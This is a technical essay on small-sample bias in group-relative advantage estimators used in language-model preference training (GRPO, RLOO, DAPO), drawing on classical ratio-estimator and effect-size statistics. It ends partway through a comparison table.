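# Small-sample estimator bias in preference optimization and its effect on learned behaviour

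## How preference training scores groups of sampled answers

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which developers push the model toward answers that people, or an automatic checker, rate above others. Many current methods sample several answers to the same prompt and score each one against the rest. The group is small, commonly between two and 64 answers, so each score is a statistical estimate from a small sample. Averages estimated this way are noisy, and ratios and standardized scores can also be wrong on average, a problem statisticians have long known about. It is harder to determine whether such errors cancel out over thousands of updates or affect the finished model's behaviour.

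### From a reward to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward is a number attached to an answer. In mathematics, it is often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, which a program can check. No program can check helpfulness or tone, so developers have people pick the better of two answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They use its output as the reward.

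Training tries to raise the expected reward, meaning the average over all answers the policy might give. Nobody can list all those answers, but a classical identity turns the problem into one of sampling:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The left side is the policy gradient, the direction in the model's parameters along which expected reward increases fastest. On the right, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. Training therefore samples an answer and moves the parameters in that direction, further if the reward is higher. This gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, every update strongly raises the probability of the sampled answer, and good answers gain on bad ones only through small differences between large updates.

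The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, a reference level of reward for the prompt. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this does not change the average update if the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. The probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel on average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

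A natural baseline is the expected reward, which has to be estimated. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional network to predict it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues objected that this network is typically about as large as the policy. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, and they sampled 64 answers per question. In the same month, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to training from human feedback. Kool, van Hoof and Welling had published RLOO in 2019. By November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, were describing such group-relative methods as the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement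 learning.

### Three formulas, one group

Write $G$ for the group size, $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the rewards and $\bar r$ for their mean. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others, leaving out the answer it is scoring:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Mean-centring subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer's own reward:

$$A_i^{\text{centred}} = r_i - \bar r$$

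GRPO in its original form standardizes, which means that it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The mean-centred form is the newer of the two GRPO variants. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by $s$ and by answer length and named the result Dr. GRPO.

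Suppose a model answers a problem four times and only the last answer is right, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875}$, about 0.433. The other three rewards average 0 for the right answer and one third for each wrong answer.

| Advantage | Each wrong answer | Right answer | Wrong, if the 1 becomes 10 | Right, if the 1 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
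| RLOO | −0.33 | 1.00 | −3.33 | 10.00 |
| Mean-centred | −0.25 | 0.75 | −2.50 | 7.50 |
| Standardized (GRPO) | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

With a reward of 10 instead of 1, the first two rows grow tenfold and the standardized advantages do not change. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the standardized advantages unchanged. Replacing 1 with 10 multiplies all the rewards by 10 only because the others are zero. In a group with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, raising the top reward to 10 would change all four standardized advantages. Groups of two are the extreme case, since the standardized advantages of two unequal rewards are always +1 and −1, however wide the gap.

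Definitions of the denominator vary. *DeepSeekMath* gives it only as "std". Vojnovic and Yun divide by $G$ inside the square root, as above. The other common convention divides by $G-1$, which would change the scores in the example to −0.5 and 1.5. Implementations also add a small positive number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does, so the invariance is very slightly inexact in practice.

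If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would be zero under all three formulas (taking GRPO's 0/0 as zero). A unanimous group, where all rewards are equal, gives no update, so the model learns only from mixed groups. How often each kind occurs depends on the pass rate $p$, the probability that the current model's answer earns reward 1. At a pass rate of 25%, about a third of all groups of four are unanimous.

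*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs with the better answer marked. DPO does not sample from the model during training, so it has no groups to score, and it does not use a separate reward model. A logistic model of choice relates each label to the probabilities of the two answers, so the sample size that matters is the number of labelled pairs.

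### Biased relative to what

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at a fixed quantity, the target. Its bias is the average guess minus the target, and its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance of the guesses from the target, equals the squared bias plus the variance. During training, random errors in the guesses push the model in different directions from one update to the next, so much of their effect cancels, but a bias keeps pushing it in the same direction for as long as the cause of the bias persists.

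Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the bias and mean squared error of the leave-one-out form as an estimator of the gradient of expected reward. The estimator is unbiased. The leading term of its mean squared error shrinks as $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and equals the error of an ideal method that knows the prompt's true expected reward. Estimating the baseline from the group adds an error that shrinks faster, as $1/G^2$.

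Whether a method is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate, so papers in this field can call the same method biased and unbiased without contradicting each other. Liu and colleagues present Dr. GRPO as the unbiased repair of GRPO. *DisCO* (2025) finds that Dr. GRPO still has a "difficulty bias" because it weights each question by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The gradient of expected reward contains the same weight, so it is a fault only if the goal is for hard and easy questions to count equally. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find a bias only when the average is restricted to mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. They state that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate when unanimous groups are included.

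Most of the disagreements come down to which of these targets an author has in mind:

- **Expected reward.** The ideal update is the policy gradient above. Training from human feedback usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage, and the target then includes that penalty.
- **The method's own large-group limit.** The ideal is whatever the same formula would do with unlimited samples per prompt. This is the natural yardstick for the cost of a small group, but it takes the formula's goal for granted.
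- **A distribution of human opinion.** The ideal model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this distributional pluralism and insist that any such claim name its population.

The last target can conflict with expected reward. Suppose 70% of a population favours answer A and 30% favours B, and a developer rewards each answer with its share of support. A model that always says A then earns the highest expected reward, but it misrepresents the 30% it was also meant to reflect. Correcting for small samples can't fix this, because even an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient would lead training to that model.

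### Rescaling, finite-group bias and large-group distortion

Even when the goal is fixed as expected reward, "bias" covers effects with different causes and remedies. These effects can be separated in a toy case where a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives exact formulas for the average update in this setting. The table applies them to a hard prompt with a 5% pass rate and to one with a 50% pass rate.

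| Average push toward the right answer | Hard prompt (5%) | Even prompt (50%) | Hard relative to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of expected reward (also RLOO, any $G$) | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.19 |
| Mean-centred, $G=4$ | 0.036 | 0.188 | 0.19 |
| Standardized, very large $G$ | 0.218 | 0.500 | 0.44 |
| Standardized, $G=4$ | 0.081 | 0.404 | 0.20 |

Bay and Yearick prove that the mean-centred advantage is always $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, where $G$ is the group size, whatever the rewards. In groups of four, mean-centring therefore shrinks every advantage by a quarter and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If every prompt has the same group size, the factor is constant and a higher learning rate can make up the difference. But if the training loss contains a separate drift penalty, shrinking the advantages alone makes the penalty relatively stronger, by a factor of 2 for groups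 of two and by under 2% for groups of 64.

The jump from 0.19 to 0.44 is a large-group distortion, meaning the difference between what a formula gives in the limit of very large groups and the gradient of the intended objective. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards hardly vary, and sampling more answers does not remove that weight because it comes from the formula. Liu and colleagues call this effect "question-level difficulty bias".

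Finite-group bias is the gap between the average update at the actual group size and the formula's large-group limit. Here it is the difference between the last two rows, and it vanishes as $G$ grows. At $G=4$ the bias is largest for the hard prompt, mainly because 81% of its groups are unanimous and contribute nothing to the update.

In this example the two errors act in opposite directions and nearly cancel in a small group, so the ratio is close to the one given by the gradient of expected reward. Correcting only the finite-group bias would move the ratio from 0.20 toward 0.44, further from the intended value. A more accurate estimate of the standardized score therefore does not necessarily improve training.

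### What counts as a learned preference

These quantities describe how the model is pushed during training, but a claim about what it has internalized needs something measurable at the end of training. The learned preference between two competing answers is the relative probability the trained model gives them, $\pi(A \mid x)$ against $\pi(B \mid x)$. This definition implies nothing about wants or inner states. It also differs from asking the model which answer it prefers, because the reply would be one more sampled answer.

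Researchers can measure a model's policy exactly when the answers are short. Gao and colleagues had a nine-billion-parameter model answer four-option questions with a single letter, so its policy on each question consisted of four probabilities, available directly from the network's output. Essays and long conversations have too many possible versions to list, so researchers have to compare the probabilities of particular texts or sample many answers and count the results.

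A biased update affects the learned preference if it moves the stationary policy, a distribution over answers that further training leaves unchanged on average, or if training stops before reaching that policy. In the toy case above, without a penalty, the bias does not move the stationary policy. The update in every row of the table pushes toward the right answer at every pass rate between 0 and 1, so all the methods would eventually put all the probability on that answer, at different speeds. With a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, the stationary policy depends on the strength of the update as well as its direction, so bias can move it. The same can happen when rewards conflict about which answer is better.

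## Bias in ratios and standardized scores from small samples

In a standardized score, the group mean and the standard deviation both come from the same few samples. Statisticians faced this problem decades earlier in household surveys, factory quality control and the pooling of small experiments. In that classical setting, $n$ is the sample size, which corresponds to the group size $G$.

### Why a ratio of averages is biased

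Suppose a clerk handles orders that take either one minute or three minutes, with equal probability. An order takes two minutes on average, so the long-run rate is 0.5 orders per minute. An observer estimates this rate by timing two orders and dividing two by the total number of minutes. A quarter of the time, both orders are short and the estimate is 1. Half the time, there is one of each and the estimate is 0.5. In the remaining quarter, both are long and the estimate is 0.33. These estimates average 0.583, about 17% too high, even though the observed time per order is correct on average. The bias arises because the estimate is the reciprocal of the average time, so an average one minute too short raises the estimate by 0.5, while an average one minute too long lowers it by only 0.17.

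The general case has two variables, $x$ and $y$, measured on the same $n$ items. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their sample means, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ the true means, $R = \mu_y/\mu_x$ the true ratio and $\hat R = \bar y/\bar x$ the estimate. The error is

$$\hat R - R = \frac{\bar y - R\,\bar x}{\bar x}$$

The numerator on the right is zero on average. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $1/\bar x$ with $1/\mu_x - (\bar x - \mu_x)/\mu_x^2$. After multiplying out and averaging, the first term vanishes and the second leaves

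$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - R \;\approx\; \frac{R\,\sigma_x^2 - \sigma_{xy}}{n\,\mu_x^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of $x$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of $x$ and $y$. Worthley (1967), in *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators*, credits this expression to the survey statistician William Cochran. In the clerk's case $y$ is always 1, so the covariance is zero and the formula gives a bias of 0.0625, against the exact 0.083. With eight timed orders it gives 0.0156, against 0.0172.

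The covariance matters because errors in the numerator and denominator can cancel. If $y$ tends to be high when $x$ is high, a sample that overstates the denominator tends to overstate the numerator too, so the ratio moves less. For a positive ratio, the leading bias term disappears when $\sigma_{xy}/\sigma_x^2 = R$, which means that the regression line of $y$ on $x$ passes through the origin. A negative covariance makes the bias worse.

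The formula has $\mu_x^2$ in its denominator, so as the true mean of the ratio's denominator approaches zero, the bias grows quickly and the formula becomes unreliable. The full series for $1/\bar x$ converges only when $\bar x$ lies between zero and twice its true mean. David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, observe that derivations usually assume a condition of this sort for every possible sample, which is unlikely to hold outside special situations. They justify the usual approximation without this assumption and give bounds on the approximation's error. If the ratio's denominator can be exactly zero, though, the ratio is undefined for some samples and its average does not exist.

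For a single estimate, the bias is often small compared with the random error. It cannot exceed the standard deviation of $\hat R$ multiplied by the relative spread of the denominator (the standard deviation of $\bar x$ divided by $\mu_x$). Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, repeats Cochran's rule that the bias is minor when this relative spread is below 0.1. The bias matters more when a survey takes small samples from many strata, such as districts, and adds up the results. The biases often have the same sign, so with 100 similar strata the total bias is 100 times that of one stratum, while the random error is only 10 times as large. Group-based training has the same structure, with a small group for each of thousands of prompts.

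### The standard deviation and its reciprocal

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate unbiased for any distribution, if the samples are independent. Here $S$ denotes the square root of that estimate, and $s$ denotes the version that divides by $n$, as in the GRPO formula above. $S$ still underestimates the standard deviation on average, because the square root curve flattens as it rises. Overestimating the variance therefore raises $S$ by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers $S$.

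For normally distributed data, the average of $S$ is $c_4\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation and

$$c_4 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Control charts, which monitor a factory's output through small batches of measurements, routinely use $c_4$. The default method in SAS's *SCHART Statement* divides each batch's $S$ by its $c_4$ and averages the results.

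Standardization uses $1/S$, however, and the bias of the reciprocal is larger and upward:

$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right] = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{2}}\;\frac{\Gamma((n-2)/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}$$

| Sample size $n$ | Average of $S/\sigma$ ($c_4$) | Average of $\sigma/S$ | Largest possible standardized value, using $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
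| 8 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 3.87 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 7.94 |

The first two numerical columns assume normal data, and the last holds for any data. At $n=2$, $S$ is proportional to the gap between the two values, and tiny gaps are common enough to make the average of $1/S$ infinite. Correcting $S$ before dividing by it removes only part of the bias. At $n=4$, $S/c_4$ is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma$, but its reciprocal still overestimates $1/\sigma$ by 27% on average.

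This bias arises when researchers pool experiments and divide the difference between treated and control group means by a standard deviation to make studies with different scales comparable. Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, proved that for normal data with equal variances this estimate averages $\delta/c(m)$, where $\delta$ is the true standardized effect and $m$ is the number of degrees of freedom behind the standard deviation ($n-1$ for a single group of $n$). The factor $1/c(m)$ is the average of $\sigma/S$ in the table. With five subjects per group and a standard deviation from the control group alone, the overestimate is about 25%. Adding more studies of the same size does not remove the bias, because the pooled average then "estimates the wrong quantity more precisely".

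Hedges's correction multiplies the estimate by $c(m)$, which is close to $1 - 3/(4m-1)$. Because $c(m)$ is a fixed number below 1, it shrinks the random error along with the bias. In the example with five subjects per group, it removes the 25% overestimate and cuts the variance by 36%.

The proof requires normal data and a numerator that is independent of the standard deviation $S$. A difference between group means meets the second requirement because the mean and standard deviation of a normal sample are independent. The average of the quotient is therefore the average numerator times the average of $1/S$. But rewards of 0 and 1 are far from normal. In some groups every reward is the same, so $S$ is zero and the average of $1/S$ does not exist.

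### Scores that belong to their own sample

GRPO calculates the standard deviation from a group of rewards that includes the one being scored. A reward far from the mean therefore increases the standard deviation used to scale it, so the independence requirement fails even when rewards are normally distributed. This dependence is strong enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

To see this, compare an item's true standardized value, $t_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, with the score it gets within its group, $z_i = (x_i - \bar x)/s$. Over many groups, fit the straight line that best predicts $z_i$ from $t_i$. A slope of 1 would mean that scores have the right size on average. Since $t_i$ has a variance of 1, the slope is the average of $z_i t_i$, and within any one group

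$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i t_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{s\,\sigma} = \frac{s}{\sigma}$$

The slope is therefore $\mathbb{E}[s]/\sigma$, which is below 1 for any distribution and any group size. For normal data in groups of four, it is 0.80. If the centred value and $s$ were independent, the slope would be 1.20, the product of the slope from mean-centring alone (0.75) and the average of $\sigma/s$ (1.60). The reciprocal factor therefore predicts scores that are 20% too large, whereas the actual scores are 20% too small. Applying Hedges's factor for a group of four, 0.72, would lower the slope further, to 0.58.

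For normal data, a score's numerator and denominator are independent again if both the mean and the standard deviation come from the other members of the group. Hedges's factor then applies with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, but it has more inflation to correct. Uncorrected scores are 77% too large on average in a group of four, where three others supply the standard deviation, and the inflation is infinite in a group of three.

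The same dependence puts a ceiling on the score. Let $d$ be one item's deviation from the group mean. All the deviations sum to zero, so the other $n-1$ must sum to $-d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$, the total when they are all equal. Therefore

$$n s^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|d|}{s} \le \sqrt{n-1}$$

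The economist Paul Samuelson published this bound in "How Deviant Can You Be?" (1968). Jensen (1999), in *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory*, traces it to an 1880 theorem by Edmond Laguerre about the roots of polynomials, with several rediscoveries in between. Jensen's survey also includes a more general version, in which the $k$-th largest value is at most $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ standard deviations above the mean. When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ answers are right, each right answer scores exactly this maximum. In the earlier example with four answers, a lone right answer therefore scores 1.73, and if two are right, each scores 1.

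At $n=2$, two unequal rewards always have standardized scores of $1$ and $-1$, the largest magnitude possible, so the scores show only which reward is higher. Averaged over many pairs, they reflect how often one answer beats another, but not by how much.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found this ceiling in data on computer disk drives that worked in groups of 14. Across more than 45,000 groups, the standardized scores for how busy each drive was stopped abruptly at 3.474. This is $13/\sqrt{14}$, the largest value possible when the standard deviation uses the divisor $n-1$, although the team that supplied the data had suggested physical constraints as the cause. If two drives in a group are equally far above the rest, neither can score more than 2.36, so a second faulty drive makes the first harder to detect. Shiffler pointed out in 1988 that a rule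 flagging values more than four standard deviations from the mean can never flag anything in a small data set, which by the same formula means any sample of 17 or fewer.

An outlier also changes the scores of the other answers in its group. In a group with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the top answer scores 1.34, and the scores of the answers with rewards 0 and 2 are 1.79 apart. If the top reward rises to 10, its score rises only to 1.70, but the gap between those two answers shrinks to 0.50. At a top reward of 100, the score is 1.73 and the gap is 0.05. Standardization therefore limits the effect of one extreme reward, but it nearly erases the differences among the remaining answers in that group.

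### Correcting a ratio

Hedges could calculate a correction in advance because, for normal data, the relative bias depends only on the sample size. The bias of a ratio depends on means, variances and a covariance, all unknown, so most corrections have to estimate the bias from the same small sample.

The direct approach is to put sample values into the Taylor formula. Let $c_{xx}$ be the sample variance of $x$ divided by $\bar x^2$, and $c_{xy}$ the sample covariance divided by $\bar x\bar y$, both with the divisor $n-1$. The estimated bias, as a fraction of the ratio, is $(c_{xx} - c_{xy})/n$. Tin's estimator subtracts it, while Beale's, published three years earlier in 1962, places the two parts in a quotient:

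$$\hat R_{\text{Tin}} = \hat R\left(1 + \frac{c_{xy} - c_{xx}}{n}\right), \qquad \hat R_{\text{Beale}} = \hat R\;\frac{1 + c_{xy}/n}{1 + c_{xx}/n}$$

These formulas are for a population much larger than the sample. Both remove the $1/n$ term, but Beale's adjusts the ratio less. Tin compared the two with the plain ratio and a version of the jackknife, and found Beale's the least biased and his own the most efficient. Worthley reports that the "small samples" in that comparison had 50 observations.

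The jackknife, which Maurice Quenouille set out in general form in 1956, needs no formula for the bias. It assumes only that the bias can be written as $a_1/n + a_2/n^2 + \dots$, with unknown constants. The procedure is to calculate the estimate from the whole sample, recalculate it $n$ times with a different observation left out each time, and average those $n$ results. Call this average $\bar R_{(-)}$. Each recalculation uses $n-1$ observations, so its leading bias is $a_1/(n-1)$, which exceeds the original bias by $a_1/(n(n-1))$. The gap between the two estimates is thus a small, visible piece of the bias. Multiplying it by $n-1$ recovers the whole leading term, as *A Few Equivalent Perspectives on Jackknife Bias Correction* (2022) explains, and subtracting the result gives

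$$\hat R_J = \hat R - (n-1)\big(\bar R_{(-)} - \hat R\big) = n\hat R - (n-1)\bar R_{(-)}$$

The jackknife leaves a bias of order $1/n^2$. Quenouille's conditions include that the estimator has a Taylor expansion, which is a problem for standardized scores in tiny groups. Leaving one answer out of a group of two leaves a single value with no spread. Leaving out the only right answer in a larger group leaves answers that all have the same reward, so the standardized score becomes 0/0.

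Hartley and Ross found an exact correction in 1954 by starting from a different estimate, the average $\bar q$ of the individual ratios $q_i = y_i/x_i$. Since $q_i x_i = y_i$, the definition of covariance gives $\mathbb{E}[q] = R - \mathrm{Cov}(q,x)/\mu_x$, with no Taylor expansion. The ordinary sample covariance is an unbiased estimate of the true one, so adding it back removes the bias completely:

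$$\hat R_{HR} = \bar q + \frac{1}{\mu_x}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)(x_i - \bar x)$$

This works for any sample of two or more, but it requires the true mean of the denominator. A survey may have that figure from a complete register, but in training, the true mean and spread of a prompt's rewards are unknown and have to be estimated from the group. All these methods adjust an estimate after calculating it. Firth's correction for logistic models, which is relevant to learning from fixed preference pairs, instead changes the equations that produce the estimate.

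### When removing bias increases the error

When the observer times one of the clerk's short orders and one long one, the plain estimate is two orders in four minutes, or 0.5 per minute. Leaving out the long order gives 1 per minute and leaving out the short one gives 0.333, for an average of 0.667. The jackknife correction then gives an estimate of $2 \times 0.5 - 0.667 = 0.333$ orders per minute.

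| Estimator | Both short | One of each | Both long | Average (true rate 0.5) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.069 |
| Beale | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.074 |
| Tin | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.521 | 0.077 |
| Jackknife | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.083 |

In this example, Hartley–Ross gives the same estimates as the jackknife. Each step down the table reduces the bias and increases the mean squared error. The serious overestimate comes from samples with two short orders, but no method changes those estimates because the samples show no variation. The methods change only the estimates from mixed samples, where the plain estimate was already right, so the jackknife gets the average right by making those estimates too low.

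With four timed orders, the jackknife reduces both the size of the bias and the mean squared error. The bias goes from 0.038 for the plain ratio to −0.007, a slight overcorrection, and the mean squared error falls from 0.027 to 0.022. Mussa gives exact formulas for a broader model in which $y$ depends linearly on $x$ with added noise and the denominator follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. The formulas imply that the effect of the jackknife that splits the sample into halves also depends on the relative spread of the denominator's sample mean. This jackknife increases the mean squared error when the spread is above about 32% and reduces it when the spread is below 25%. In between, the outcome depends on how much of the error comes from noise in $y$. The clerk's samples of two and four orders have relative spreads of 35% and 25%.

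Mean squared error for one sample is the wrong criterion, though, if many estimates will be averaged. Suppose the observer times many separate pairs of orders, calculates a rate for each pair and averages the rates. The random part of the error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the bias stays at 0.083. With three pairs, the plain ratio and the jackknife have the same mean squared error, and with four or more the jackknife's is lower. Training is much more like averaging many estimates than making a single one.

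This example makes the jackknife look better than it usually is, because its bias happens to be exactly zero at $n=2$. In general, the remaining term of order $1/n^2$ may not be small when $n$ is two or three. According to Worthley, Cochran did not expect Quenouille's method to help with small samples within strata, where survey statisticians most needed a correction.

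## Subtracting the group mean: what is and is not biased

Mean-centring does not divide by an estimate, so it avoids the ratio biases of the previous section. It raises a different concern because each answer's reward is compared with a group mean that includes that reward.

### Why an answer's own reward only rescales the update

Let $b_i$ be the leave-one-out baseline for answer $i$, the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers. The rewards in the group then sum to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$. Dividing by $G$ gives the group mean $\bar r$, and subtracting that from $r_i$ gives

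$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

This is Bay and Yearick's constant factor. The baseline $b_i$ depends only on the other answers, which the model samples independently, so subtracting it does not change the average update. On average, the leave-one-out update therefore equals the gradient of expected reward, and the mean-centred update equals $(G-1)/G$ times that gradient. The group mean includes the term $r_i/G$, and subtracting this term removes the missing $1/G$ of the gradient.

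The argument requires each reward to depend only on its own answer. If a judge ranks the answers against each other, changing one answer also changes the rewards of the others, so $b_i$ is no longer independent of answer $i$.

Recent papers agree on this result and differ mainly on how much it matters. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, call the mean-centred estimator biased and give the same factor. *Le Critique* (2026) describes it as "technically" biased but harmless, because it differs from the leave-one-out form only by a constant factor. The factor does matter if the group size varies. Gong and colleagues' method periodically updates the group size during training, and they use the leave-one-out form. With mean-centring, switching from groups of two to groups of 16 would nearly double the average update, from 0.50 to 0.94 of the gradient.

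### The error in mixed groups

Yang and colleagues study rewards of 0 and 1 and define an answer's true advantage as $r_i - p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The estimate $r_i - \bar r$ differs from it by $p - \bar r$, which is the same for every answer in the group. According to their theorem, the estimated advantage in mixed groups is too low on average when $p$ is below one half, too high when $p$ is above it, and unbiased only when $p$ is exactly one half.

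The error comes from leaving the unanimous groups out of the average. When a hard prompt produces a unanimous group, the answers are usually all wrong and the group mean is 0. Without those zeros, the average of the remaining group means is higher:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

When a prompt has a 10% pass rate and groups contain eight answers, all eight are wrong 43% of the time and almost never all right. The denominator is therefore 0.57, and the baseline in mixed groups averages 0.176 instead of 0.1, which makes their advantages 0.076 too low on average. The average error never exceeds $1/G$ in size, and for a fixed pass rate it shrinks exponentially as groups grow. In groups of 64, the error for this prompt is about 0.0001.

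Yang and colleagues also calculate how often the error has this sign, assuming pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For group sizes from 2 to 8, mixed groups underestimate the advantage more than 63% of the time when the pass rate is below 50%, and more than 78% of the time when it is below 25%. By symmetry, they overestimate it equally often on the corresponding easy prompts. At $G=2$, a mixed group always underestimates the advantage when the pass rate is below 50%, because its mean is always 0.5. At $G=8$, this happens 64% of the time. The 64% figure counts all pass rates below 50% equally, although very hard prompts produce few mixed groups. Weighting each pass rate by its chance of producing a mixed group lowers the figure to 58%.

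When the pass rate is below $1/G$, every mixed group underestimates the advantage, because it contains at least one right answer and so its mean is at least $1/G$. This applies to the 10% prompt in groups of eight, where $1/G$ is 12.5%.

The abstract of an earlier version of the paper called the group-relative advantage "inherently biased" without mentioning the restriction to mixed groups. The current version states that the group mean is unbiased when all groups are counted, and its conclusion uses the narrower phrase "conditional estimation bias", which the mathematics supports.

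### Why the error does not distort the average update

Unanimous groups produce no update, so only mixed groups drive learning. Yang and colleagues defend the restriction on this ground, but the average update also depends on how often mixed groups occur, and this frequency offsets the error.

Their formulas let us check this for the 10% prompt. In mixed groups of eight, the average advantage is 0.788 for a right answer, whose true value is 0.9, and −0.168 for a wrong answer, whose true value is −0.1. But 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where the advantage is zero. Including those zeros brings the average for wrong answers to −0.0875. Both averages are then seven eighths of their true values, which is the factor $(G-1)/G$ again.

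Removing the error could even make things slightly worse. Suppose training knew the exact pass rate and used it as the baseline in mixed groups, but still skipped unanimous groups. The average update would be the gradient of the pass rate, $\nabla p$, multiplied by

$$1 - p\,(1-p)^{G-1} - (1-p)\,p^{G-1}$$

An exact baseline gives the correct average gradient only if training also uses the unanimous groups, where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. An all-wrong group would push down the wrong answers it contains, and skipping it loses that push. Hard prompts lose more than those with a 50% pass rate. For groups of eight, an exact baseline that skips unanimous groups keeps 95% of the correct average gradient at a 10% pass rate and 99% at a 50% pass rate, whereas the ordinary group mean keeps 87.5% at both.

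### Skipping, replacing or retrying unanimous groups

The frequency of mixed groups stops offsetting the error if training interferes with that frequency. Let $q = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ be the chance that a group is mixed. Since unanimous groups contribute zero, the average over all groups is $q$ times the average over mixed groups. The average update from a mixed group is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update} \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{q}$$

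Hard prompts rarely produce mixed groups, but the updates from those groups are larger in exact proportion to their rarity. There are at least three ways to handle a unanimous group in training.

One option is to skip the group and leave a zero in its place in the batch. Each prompt then contributes $q$ times the expression above, and $q$ cancels. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves a similar lemma for removing individual answers with zero advantage, and warns that the sum must still be divided by the original group size to keep the scale unchanged.

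The trainer can replace a unanimous group with one from another randomly drawn prompt. DAPO, a widely used 2025 variant of GRPO, does this under the name "dynamic sampling". A prompt now fills a place in the batch with probability proportional to $q$, so $q$ cancels again, leaving a common factor $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the average of $q$ over the dataset. Bay and Yearick estimate the share of unanimous groups on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At $G=8$, 44% of groups would be unanimous, so replacement would make the average update about 1.8 times as large for every prompt. The factor changes as the model improves, so it acts much like a slowly varying learning rate.

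Alternatively, it can retry the same prompt until a mixed group appears. Every prompt is then included in the batch, however rare its mixed groups are, so nothing cancels the $1/q$. The table compares the three policies for groups of eight and a dataset with equal numbers of three kinds of prompt. It shows weights and updates as multiples of each prompt's own gradient $\nabla p$.

| Pass rate of the prompt | 1% | 10% | 50% |
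|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are mixed | 8% | 57% | 99% |
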